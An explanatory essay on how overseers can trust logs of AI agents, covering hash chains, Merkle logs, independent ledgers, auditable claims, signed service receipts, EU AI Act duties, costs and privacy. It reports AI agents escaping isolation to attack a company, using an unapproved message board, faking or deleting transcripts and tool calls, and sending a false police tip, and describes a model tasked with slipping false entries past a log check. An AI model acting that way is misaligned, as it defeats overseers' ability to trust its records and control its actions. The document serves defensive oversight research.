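An overseer who uses a display or a monitor assumes that the record behind it is true. Agents have already given people reason to doubt this assumption. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board. They also found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

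Entries also go missing by accident, through software faults. Cryptographic tools are good at detecting edits, but they do not detect when the software failed to write an entry.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it. If *eᵢ* is entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then *hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁). Three entries from the bus run might look like this, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

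| Entry | Text | Calculated from | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the passenger counts | The text | 4f1a |
| 2 | Opened the newspaper article | The text and 4f1a | b83c |
| 3 | Ran the script comparing April with January | The text and b83c | 09e7 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Opened the fare table". The new fingerprint is d215, which doesn't match the stored b83c. If they replace b83c with d215, entry 3 stops matching, because its fingerprint came from b83c. If they recalculate entry 3's fingerprint too, the chain ends in 6ba0 and every link matches again.

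The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else has kept the original final fingerprint, 09e7, as a checkpoint. That person doesn't need to see the log. If an auditor later receives a log that ends in 6ba0, the mismatch shows that something changed. The checkpoint also reveals whether someone has cut the log short, which the chain alone can't do because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

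A digital signature stops outsiders from forging a new chain, but an operator who holds the signing key can sign a new chain as easily as the old one, so the checkpoint is still needed.

Brömme proposes sending checkpoints to a blockchain or a similar service outside the agents' environment. A checkpoint proves that the log existed in a given form by the time the service recorded it. An operator who sends one every hour can still rewrite entries made since the last one, so Brömme would send important events, such as approvals and external actions, immediately and batch the rest. K-Dense BYOK keeps its log on a machine where the agent can run commands, and regular checkpoints would limit what the agent could alter unnoticed.

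The software also has to put every event into one fixed format before hashing it. Otherwise, two systems could record the same event with its fields in a different order and get different hashes.

### Merkle logs

To check one entry against a chain's final fingerprint, an auditor has to work through all the later entries. A Merkle log avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, the software combines fingerprints 1 and 2, combines 3 and 4, then combines the two results into one fingerprint called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies fingerprint 4 and the combination of 1 and 2, and the auditor recalculates the root. That proof takes two fingerprints, and a proof for a log of a million entries takes only about 20. The operator can also prove efficiently that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added at the end.

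*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree-based log for an untrusted logger. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that particular events are still in the log and that it is consistent with what they saw before.

Public logs of the certificates that identify websites also use Merkle trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, lets anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator cannot provide the proof, that is evidence that the log has not worked correctly.

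### A valid log that leaves things out

Chains and Merkle logs protect integrity but not completeness, because an action that the harness never logged has no fingerprint. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made the harness write a false log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and adding a sentence that the model never produced in the other 14. The chain verified all 28 logs as intact, but a log kept outside the harness showed that all 28 were false.

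Neither result is surprising. The harness calculated the fingerprints from entries that were already false, so the chain had nothing to detect. The test of the outside log was easy because the researchers knew in advance what they had falsified.

In a more informative case, entries went missing without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection in its log. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved log was accurate in what it recorded but omitted tool calls the model had made, with no sign of a gap.

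Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses with the outside record. They found 33 (9 percent) that would have misled a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. The rate of missing entries therefore seems to depend heavily on the harness, and an overseer with only the logs cannot tell which harnesses omit more entries.

The researchers also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software could only add to, one of them with a checksum. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model did the audit by reading the source code. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen frameworks and partial credit on the sixteenth. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the audit but not this finding.

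### An account kept outside the harness

Even a harness that keeps a poor log has to call the model and act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of activity from outside the harness. A proxy, a program that all traffic to and from the model passes through, saved every request and reply. Their software also logged every process that started and every file that changed, in a record they called the ledger.

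A program then compared the two records in both directions. If an item is in the ledger but not in the harness's log, the harness left it out. If an item is in the log but not in the ledger, someone added or rewrote it. Each log format needs a short set of rules for dividing the log into items, plus a list of exceptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes.

| Test | False logs detected | Clean logs flagged as containing additions or rewrites |
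|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| First set, with the originals available and rules written for these logs | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Second set, reading one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 after the researchers added exceptions |
| Third set, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

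The third set is the best evidence, because the researchers committed to the rules before the logs existed. It produced no false alarms in 84 logs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. The comparison in the other direction found omissions in 15 of the 84 logs, but these were real gaps caused by SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

In the second set, the comparison flagged about a third of the clean logs, mostly for a single harmless reason that the researchers had anticipated in one log format but not in two others. An overseer might see similar false alarms when first trying the method on a new harness.

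Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. The model found one weakness in the first round. The researchers fixed it with a one-line change, and all 50 attempts in the second round failed. The stricter rule flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, while the original rule had flagged none.

In a harder experiment, the harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic also showed a pass. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. Checking the exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to alter, and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

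The ledger is independent of the agent, but the operator runs the system that keeps it and could rewrite both records. To guard against this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the third set, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This safeguard is weaker when the provider is also the operator, as Anthropic was when its model sent the false police tip.

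These runs lasted at most seven minutes. Nobody has yet reported the same test on day-long runs, where overseers most need help.

### Can a careful reader spot the change?

An overseer without a second record might try to detect tampering by reading the log closely. Dai and colleagues tested this by removing, changing or inserting one item in each of 115 logs. Readers saw one version at a time and judged whether someone had altered it.

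| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Clean logs judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The alterations were hard to detect because the researchers had refined them until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick the altered one more often than chance. Careless tampering would be easier to notice, and newer models might do better. But omissions leave any reader little evidence. DeepSeek judged 8 of 14 incomplete aider logs unfaithful, compared with 11 of 14 honest logs.

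The models also overstated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent. When answering questions about each run, they quoted passages and labeled whether each rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled about 87 percent of its passages as having such support, but the share was 69 percent under a fixed rule. Gemini's figures were 96 and 41 percent, and DeepSeek's were 94 and 48 percent. Some of the quoted passages did not exist. An overseer should therefore be wary when a monitor's list labels a claim as independently supported, and could have software look up who wrote each cited passage.

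Giving the models the ledger hardly changed how often they correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on. The researchers did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a model might be useful for that. Of the methods they tested, only the mechanical comparison found nearly all of the alterations.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Even the most careful reading of an agent's log cannot settle some claims about the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) identifies these claims. It defines a claim as auditable if the claim specifies four things before anyone gives a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

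An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if they establish that every action within its scope was recorded and complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

For example, suppose the transport office claims that its agent used no source except the operator's passenger counts, and the harness's log lists only those counts. The agent may have opened nothing else, or it may also have opened the newspaper article and the harness failed to log that. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which happened.

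Zhao and colleagues state this as the same-records lemma. They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If a sound rule reads the same records in two possible histories, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, it must return "undecidable" in both.

The rule uses only the records, so it gives the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the one where it is true, so "undecidable" is the only verdict left.

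The lemma explains why a claim about every action is easier to refute than to support. One authentic record of the agent opening the article refutes the office's claim, even if other entries are missing, because the agent opened it in every history that fits the record. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every history with a hidden violation. The auditor can't do this if the agent's own team writes all the records, because the team could leave out a violation and produce the same records as if the claim were true.

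Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't reveal an action that was never logged. The missing action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint made from them, so both verify whether or not it happened. The auditor needs a record that would have shown the violation, such as a log from a proxy run by the office's IT department that all of the agent's web traffic must pass through.

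### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues apply this to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make the claim auditable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The policy requires a person to approve each of these emails before it is sent, specifying the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

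Three separate systems keep the records. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and the firm's mail gateway records every delivery.

| Evidence about an email | Finding |
|---|---|
| All three records agree on the recipient and file, and the approval came four seconds before delivery. | This email met the policy. |
| A user confirmed the email in the agent's chat window, but the complete approval log holds no approval for it. | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted. |
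| The agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. | Undecidable |
| The gateway delivered a fourth email from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. | Undecidable |

The second email alone refutes the March claim. The chat confirmation doesn't count as an approval because the agent's own interface wrote it, and the policy requires an approval from the authorisation server. The verdict also depends on the server's log being complete, because the violation is a missing approval. For the third email, a missing approval doesn't prove a violation, because the approval could have been in the lost log.

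A valid signature doesn't show that a log is complete. The agent's log is signed and chained, and its three entries verify, but the fourth email is missing from it. Without an outside checkpoint, the firm could have removed an entry and rebuilt the chain. The agent may also have sent the email by a route that its harness doesn't log, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no approval for the email, but the email counts as a violation only if the agent sent it. A gateway that recorded which program submitted each email could show whether the agent did.

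If the agent's log had been the only record, an auditor would have seen three entries and a valid chain, with no reason to suspect a fourth email. With the gateway's count, the auditor knows to ask why the fourth email isn't in the log, though the count alone doesn't explain it.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The lemma follows from logic alone, but the other results depend on a model of what each party can do. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, and their email records are invented.

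The model assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. The faked tool calls in the OpenAI incident suggest that this assumption is too generous. The limits on supporting a claim hold without it, since more ways to falsify a log can only make a claim harder to support. But refutations become weaker. The gateway confirms that the second email went out, but the agent shares a mail account, so only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If that entry might be false or mistaken, an auditor would want the gateway to identify the sender before calling the claim contradicted.

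The model also assumes that an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it. Those records are enough to support a claim only if every relevant action passes through the writer, and a configuration error like the one behind Anthropic's break-ins can open another route. Dai and colleagues prevented this in their third set by making the recording proxy the only way out of the test network, and no connection bypassed it. This would be much harder for an office to arrange for an agent on an employee's laptop with an ordinary internet connection.

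Approvals raise a similar problem. In the model, an approval recorded for a signed-in account counts as the account holder's own, but an agent working in its user's browser, where the user is already signed in, might itself be able to click the approval.

The definition of soundness matters most for targeted review. A sound rule must never be wrong, but an overseer deciding what to check needs probabilities rather than proof. If a harness's log has matched the gateway's for a year, a hidden email this month is unlikely, though still possible. Financial auditors handle this kind of uncertainty by sampling and by setting thresholds for which errors matter. Zhao and colleagues leave both aside. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat "undecidable" as "suspicious", because that would mean spending time on many good results just because nobody kept a second record of them.

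And some claims depend on meaning. Even a complete and honest log could not settle whether January was a suitable baseline.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

The operator controls both the ledger in *Hearsay* and the gateway in the email case. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes taking the record out of the operator's hands altogether. Each outside service that an agent calls would sign a receipt for what it observed. Figuera's version, called Sello, works like this:

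1. The agent presents a signed token that authorises it to use the service. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and fingerprints of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key and submits it to a public Merkle log.
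4. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its operator has a service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt. They also cannot swap in a different encryption key without invalidating the token's signature. In the bus example, the newspaper's website would issue a receipt when the agent opened the article. The transport office could then learn that the agent had opened the article even if the harness had left it out of the log.

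A step that uses no outside service produces no receipt. The office would have no receipts for the agent's plan, the choice of January, the script it ran or the table it made, which are the steps where the agent went wrong. The receipt for the article would not show that the article influenced the baseline. An owner who finds no receipts at all cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or worked without using any participating service.

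Receipts can also go missing between the service and the owner. A Merkle proof shows that a returned receipt is in the log, but not that the search returned every matching one. A log operator could return ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests submitting receipts to several logs or downloading a whole log and searching it locally. Neither would stop a dishonest service from signing a false receipt.

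The largest obstacle to these receipts is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to take part without a legal requirement or commercial pressure. The design would also not have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The form accepted anonymous messages, so the website would have had no token identifying the agent's owner.

### What EU law requires

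The European Union's AI Act will require some logging, but much less than these designs provide. Article 12 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation.

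Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention protection against edits, a second record or a test of completeness. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

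*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12, under which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. The paper's reason is that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a reasonable view of what a useful log needs, but Article 12's wording leaves considerable room to decide which events are relevant.

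Article 14 concerns the people who use the record. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The experiments with agent traces suggest that a provider could add a detailed provenance display and still support effective oversight poorly.

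According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The 72 days that Anthropic took to discover the false tip would fit within that period, but the rule doesn't require anyone to read the logs by a certain date.

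None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

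The regulation left the wording of Articles 12 and 14 unchanged, but it allows the European Commission to limit such requirements for some Annex I products where other EU law gives equal or better protection. An agent that analyses bus ridership would probably not count as high-risk, so the transport office would have to decide for itself what to record.

Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. Zhao and colleagues examined an IETF draft on the identity and authorisation of AI agents, which requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields. The fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could be intact and still not show whether a person had approved sending a document to a particular address.

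### Looking where two records disagree

A second record can also help an overseer decide where to look, because software can list the differences between two records without any information about the task. Figuera calls a mismatch between an agent's own account and the receipts "a high-signal anomaly" but has not built a tool to detect such mismatches. The comparison by Dai and colleagues comes closest to a working version of such a tool.

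Suppose an organisation has records of 1,000 runs, 20 of which have a false or missing entry, and an overseer has time to open 30 records. If a method flags more than 30, the overseer picks 30 of them at random.

| How the overseer chooses | Records flagged | False or incomplete records among those opened |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reads every log | 59 | 5.0 |
| Comparison with an outside record, before anyone adapts the rules to the log format | 334 | 1.7 |
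| Comparison with adapted rules and 3.5 percent false alarms | 54 | 10.8 |
| Comparison with adapted rules and no false alarms | 19 | 19.4 |

*The numbers of runs are illustrative. Detection and false-alarm rates come from Dai and colleagues' tests, except 3.5 percent, which is the upper limit estimated above.*

The comparison is very useful once someone has adapted the rules. Before that, it flags so many harmless differences that the real ones are hard to find, and a model that just reads the logs does better. An organisation should therefore test the comparison on runs it already understands before overseers rely on the flags.

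These figures count false or incomplete records, but the work behind such a record may still be good. For example, after SWE-agent refused a reply with three tool calls, the model sent a single call, and the final code may have been fine. Nobody has measured how much more often an agent's result is wrong when two records disagree. Until someone does, an overseer who finds a mismatch can reasonably raise *p*, the estimated probability of an error, but has no basis for saying by how much.

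The signal is probably most valuable for claims about checks. If an agent logs that the tests passed, an outside record of processes can show whether a test program ran and its exit code. That would expose false "checked" marks like those in the 60-step example, at least where the check was supposed to run as a program. It would not reveal that a test ran but examined the wrong thing.

A flag based on mismatches is also harder to game than one based on missing check links. An agent can remove a "no check recorded" flag by writing that it made the check. To remove a mismatch, it has to make its log agree with an outside record that it can't change. Training that rewards an agent for avoiding mismatch flags should therefore push its log towards accuracy. It could also push the agent towards actions that the outside record doesn't cover, so random checks of those actions would still be worthwhile.

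In the bus example, suppose the harness failed to log the newspaper article, but the office's web proxy recorded the visit. The comparison would show one difference, and the overseer would open the article and might well ask which month the agent had used as its baseline. If the harness had logged the article, the two records would match, and the comparison would give the overseer no reason to look at January.

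## Measurements of what records cost

Keeping a second record, hashing its entries and linking them to claims all use resources. Recording may slow the agent down, the record takes up storage, building the links takes work, and the overseer has to spend time reading. Engineers often measure the machine's share to a fraction of a percent, but the overseer's time is usually the largest part of the total.

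### Slowing the agent

The largest tests come from scientific computing and involve no agents. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) measured Flowcept, the recording software that PROV-AGENT later used, on the Summit supercomputer. The tests ran up to 100,000 tasks on up to 1,680 processor cores, with and without recording. Each task only slept for 1 or 30 seconds. Recording added almost nothing to the run time in most of the 12 comparisons. The largest increase was 1.7 percent, with 100,000 one-second tasks on all 1,680 cores.

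Recording can slow small devices much more than servers. Rosendo, Mattoso and colleagues (2023), in *ProvLight*, ran artificial tasks with and without recording on 600 MHz ARM boards with 256 MB of memory. Two older tools, ProvLake and DfAnalyzer, lengthened half-second tasks by 57 and 40 percent. ProvLight lengthened them by about 1.5 percent, partly because it compresses its messages and keeps one connection open. On an ordinary cloud server, each of the three tools added less than 2 percent.

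These percentages depend heavily on how long a task lasts. ProvLight's figures for the small boards all work out to between 7 and 15 milliseconds per task, and ProvLake's to about 300. Agents' steps tend to last much longer than half a second. In a laboratory session described in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), agents made 148 model calls and 214 tool calls in 2 hours and 38 minutes. At 15 milliseconds per call, recording would have added about 5 seconds, or 0.06 percent.

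That is an extrapolation, because neither study recorded an agent. The abstract of Souza and colleagues' PROV-AGENT paper reports which queries the system supports but gives no overhead figure.

Detailed recording can also add a lot of running time. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) describes a system that tracks provenance in fine detail, much as a database would. In one test, a run that took 3.8 seconds without tracking took 11.9 seconds with it.

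### Secure logs

Three systems from 2026 add protection against tampering, and their developers measured the cost in different ways.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compared their recorder with plain logging on the same machine. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for the plain log. The median leaves out most of the work, which happens only once every 100 events, when the recorder seals a batch and prepares a signed checkpoint. This takes about 30 milliseconds, which adds an average of 300 microseconds per event, several times the median. The recorder could do this work in the background.

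The researchers project that publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or nearly $7 per checkpoint, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, or about a fifth of a cent per checkpoint. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees, which fluctuate. Larger batches cost less but leave more of the recent entries unprotected, up to 17 minutes' worth for a batch of 1,000 at one event per second.

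*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recorder for agents on personal computers. PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, mostly writing to disk, and handled about 400 actions a second.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) timed whole agent runs with and without recording. The median recorded run was 1.8 percent faster, which can only be noise. The mean was 3.2 percent slower, with a 95 percent interval from 10.5 percent faster to 16.9 percent slower. A follow-up study found that recording added about 4.6 seconds to each process, however long the process ran. That delay is trivial in a two-hour session but would more than triple the length of a two-second job.

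| System | Time | Storage | Hardware and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0.020 ms per event | 272 bytes per event | Apple M-series, 16 GB; 10,000 artificial events |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.048 ms per event | 512 bytes per event | The same |
| PunkGo | 0.7–1.3 ms per action | 448 bytes to prove one entry in a log of 10,000 | Intel i7-14700K, fast solid-state disk; 200 test actions of each type |
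| NovaFabric | No measurable slowdown; 4.6 s per process in the follow-up | 76 KB per run | 24-processor server without a graphics card; 100 recorded agent runs |

*Times per event and per action are medians.*

The systems in the table can't be ranked by speed, because they were timed on different machines doing different work. The table also covers only what reaches the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness "an explicit non-goal". PunkGo records what the agent submits and does not check that the references point to real content.

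NovaFabric's developer did measure completeness. The system recorded every expected model call and every expected call through one standard tool interface, but on average its records contained only 65 percent of the kinds of evidence each test scenario called for. Some of the missing kinds are ones it cannot yet capture. In an earlier version, the records of network calls, file events and human approvals were empty, and the software gave no error. Someone has to test for such gaps, and none of the timings include that work.

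Recording from the operating system can catch actions that the harness misses. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) attached small monitoring programs to the Linux kernel to follow processes and files. In one test, the monitor reconstructed a chain of events that passed from one process to another through a file and was missing from the application's own trace. Test workloads on two kinds of server took 0.2 to 3.5 percent longer with monitoring, a slowdown that an overseer who needs a more complete record could reasonably accept.

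### Storage

Agent frameworks differ widely in how much data they save. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave eight frameworks the same model, tools and tasks, which involved answering questions about 600 KB of documents. One framework saved nothing by default, and the others saved between 0.32 and 5.10 MB per task.

Larger records were not necessarily better. The OpenAI Agents SDK produced a 0.33 MB record and LangGraph a 5.10 MB one, yet the researchers could reconstruct the conversation history behind each model call from either. CrewAI's record was about the same size as the OpenAI SDK's but did not separate individual calls.

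Much of the excess comes from saving the whole history again at every step. If an agent reads a 2 KB file 200 times and the software saves everything read so far after each reading, it stores 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) KB, or about 40 MB. In the actual test, LangGraph stored 323 MB. Storing each repeated block only once cut the frameworks' records to about a fifth to a thirtieth of their original size, and the researchers could still restore the full records.

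### Building the links

Software can record simple links with very little processor time and storage if it does so as the agent works. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) studies agents that store memories and derive new ones from them. Recording which memory came from which took 1.8 milliseconds of processor time and 384 bytes per episode. Having a language model work out the links instead took about 14 to 16 calls per episode. One model used about 12,500 tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. Another used roughly 100,000 tokens and took more than five minutes, longer than many of the human reviews in the Magentic-UI studies.

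Other papers give the cost in money. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), having a model analyse provenance cost an average of $0.011 per case, compared with $0.003 for a single direct prompt. The five systems in *Insights Generator* (2026), which analyse whole collections of traces, averaged between $5 and $44 per analysis and took 15 to 48 minutes. For comparison, the laboratory session in *La Agente Óptima* cost $15.45 in model calls.

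Fewer measurements have been published for systems that build graphs for reviewers. Sun and colleagues build their behaviour graph without model calls. LEDGER uses a second agent to draw its links, and Kim and colleagues' case studies focus on what reviewers can see in the graph rather than on how many tokens that agent uses. Wu and colleagues rebuild links from saved logs, which adds nothing to the agent's running time but uses a model at the correction stage.

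Calling a model only when fixed rules can't decide can reduce the delay from checking records. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against a provenance graph. The fixed rules took under 10 milliseconds per trace, while each call to a model took 1.2 seconds on two high-end graphics cards. The system called the model for 3.1 percent of decisions, so the average delay was 0.073 seconds per trace instead of 2.4.

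The cheap links are also the least informative. Establishing a support link takes a judgement, and establishing a dependency link takes reruns, which may cost the most. ReplayRCA uses ten continuations to test one change. For a session that cost $15.45, ten continuations from near the start could cost about $150.

### Fifty-nine actions and one review

The median coding session in SWE-chat had 59 logged actions. At 1 millisecond each, which is close to Zhang's figures, logging them takes 0.059 seconds. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants who caught an error with the combined interface took about 230 seconds, roughly 3,900 times as long. The tasks were of different kinds, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. Even NovaFabric's 4.6 seconds would be only 2 percent of the review time.

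Doubling the speed of the log would save 0.03 seconds per run, while shortening the review by 5 percent would save more than 11 seconds, so slower recording is worthwhile if it saves even a little reading. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of a plain log for one safety check returned 79 matches, of which only one was correct. A search of their structured records returned only the correct match. At an illustrative ten seconds per match, a person would need about 13 minutes to check all 79. But the researchers planted the event and wrote the searches themselves, and they did not time any reviewers.

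Computer time for logging matters more when people review very few runs, because the software logs every action whether or not anyone reads the log. At 1 millisecond per action, logging 230,000 actions, or about 3,900 runs of 59 actions each, takes as long as one review. The monetary costs would become equal only at a much larger number of runs, since an hour of computer time usually costs far less than an hour of a reviewer's time.

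They also matter when events are very frequent. PunkGo's rate of 400 actions a second is enough for an agent that acts every few seconds, but a recorder that logged every file access on a busy server might receive thousands a second. Central storage can also become a bottleneck. When 314 machines sent records to one NovaFabric server, it accepted about 62 records a second however many were waiting. Under the heaviest load, the slowest 1 percent took at least 27 seconds, but the server lost no records.

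Screenshots can make storage the main computing demand of keeping records. At 512 bytes per event, 59 entries take about 30 KB. With an illustrative 500 KB screenshot for each action, the same run takes about 30 MB, a thousand times as much. An organisation with 10,000 such runs a day would produce 300 GB daily and need about 55 TB to keep six months of records. Yu and colleagues measured 131 MB from a single task in a working business system.

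### Privacy

Wang and colleagues list privacy exposure among the drawbacks of detailed provenance. A full trace can hold the user's prompts, passwords the agent came across and personal details from every file it opened. If the bus operator's data included passengers' complaints, the log might hold those too. Most ways of protecting this information also make the overseer's job harder.

Some designers leave sensitive material out of the log. The log in *Soei* (2026) stores fingerprints of files instead of their contents, and it mixes a random value into the fingerprints of file paths so that outsiders can't easily guess the names. A reviewer who still has the passenger counts could confirm that the agent opened that version, but couldn't recover the contents from the log if the file were lost. The prototype can check the log for tampering at about 126,000 events a second. Agent Flight Recorder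 leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy, so its log would not contain the agent's stated reason for choosing January.

Another option is to remove secrets before sharing the record. NovaFabric's redaction rules removed all 14 types of password and access key that its developer planted. At first they also removed 3 of 9 harmless items, including a program version code and a run identifier. Overseers need such identifiers to follow links. Seyedkazemi Ardebili repaired the rules, but they now let through one older type of key because it looks identical to a run identifier. Rules that recognise keys by their format would also miss most personal information, such as a passenger's account of an illness.

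Encryption with selective disclosure keeps the contents but shows a reviewer only some of them. In Agent Flight Recorder, a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates a separate key for each event:

*K* = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

*k* = HKDF(*K*, event number)

HKDF is a standard function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to 3 events out of 1,000 without revealing the others. The auditor can check each decrypted event against its fingerprint. The protection depends on the operator keeping the batch key secret, because anyone who obtains it, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

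The reviewer has to choose which events to open before seeing their contents. The unencrypted part of each entry shows details such as the time and the tool, so in the bus example it would show that the agent ran a script but not that the script used January. A monitor would have the same problem unless the operator gave it the keys or ran it in-house. Random checks would still work, because they don't require knowing the contents in advance.

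Deletion is difficult in logs designed to be permanent. Zhang suggests encrypting entries with a separate key for each person or organisation and destroying the key when someone asks for erasure. The fingerprints would still verify, because the software calculates them from the encrypted text, but nobody could read the entries. PunkGo does not yet do this. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting one event's key is not enough, because the batch key can regenerate it, and the master secret can regenerate the batch key in the same way. Storing repeated blocks only once also complicates deletion, because a block that one person wants deleted may belong to other runs.

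The simplest protection is to delete records after a fixed time, but overseers may discover a problem after the records are gone. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a 30-day limit would have removed the transcript before anyone looked. Even six months, the minimum that EU rules will generally set for high-risk systems, would have been too short for the January break-in that Anthropic's staff found in August. An organisation could delete the contents and keep the fingerprints for longer, but a reviewer could then tell only that a run had taken place, not what the agent did.
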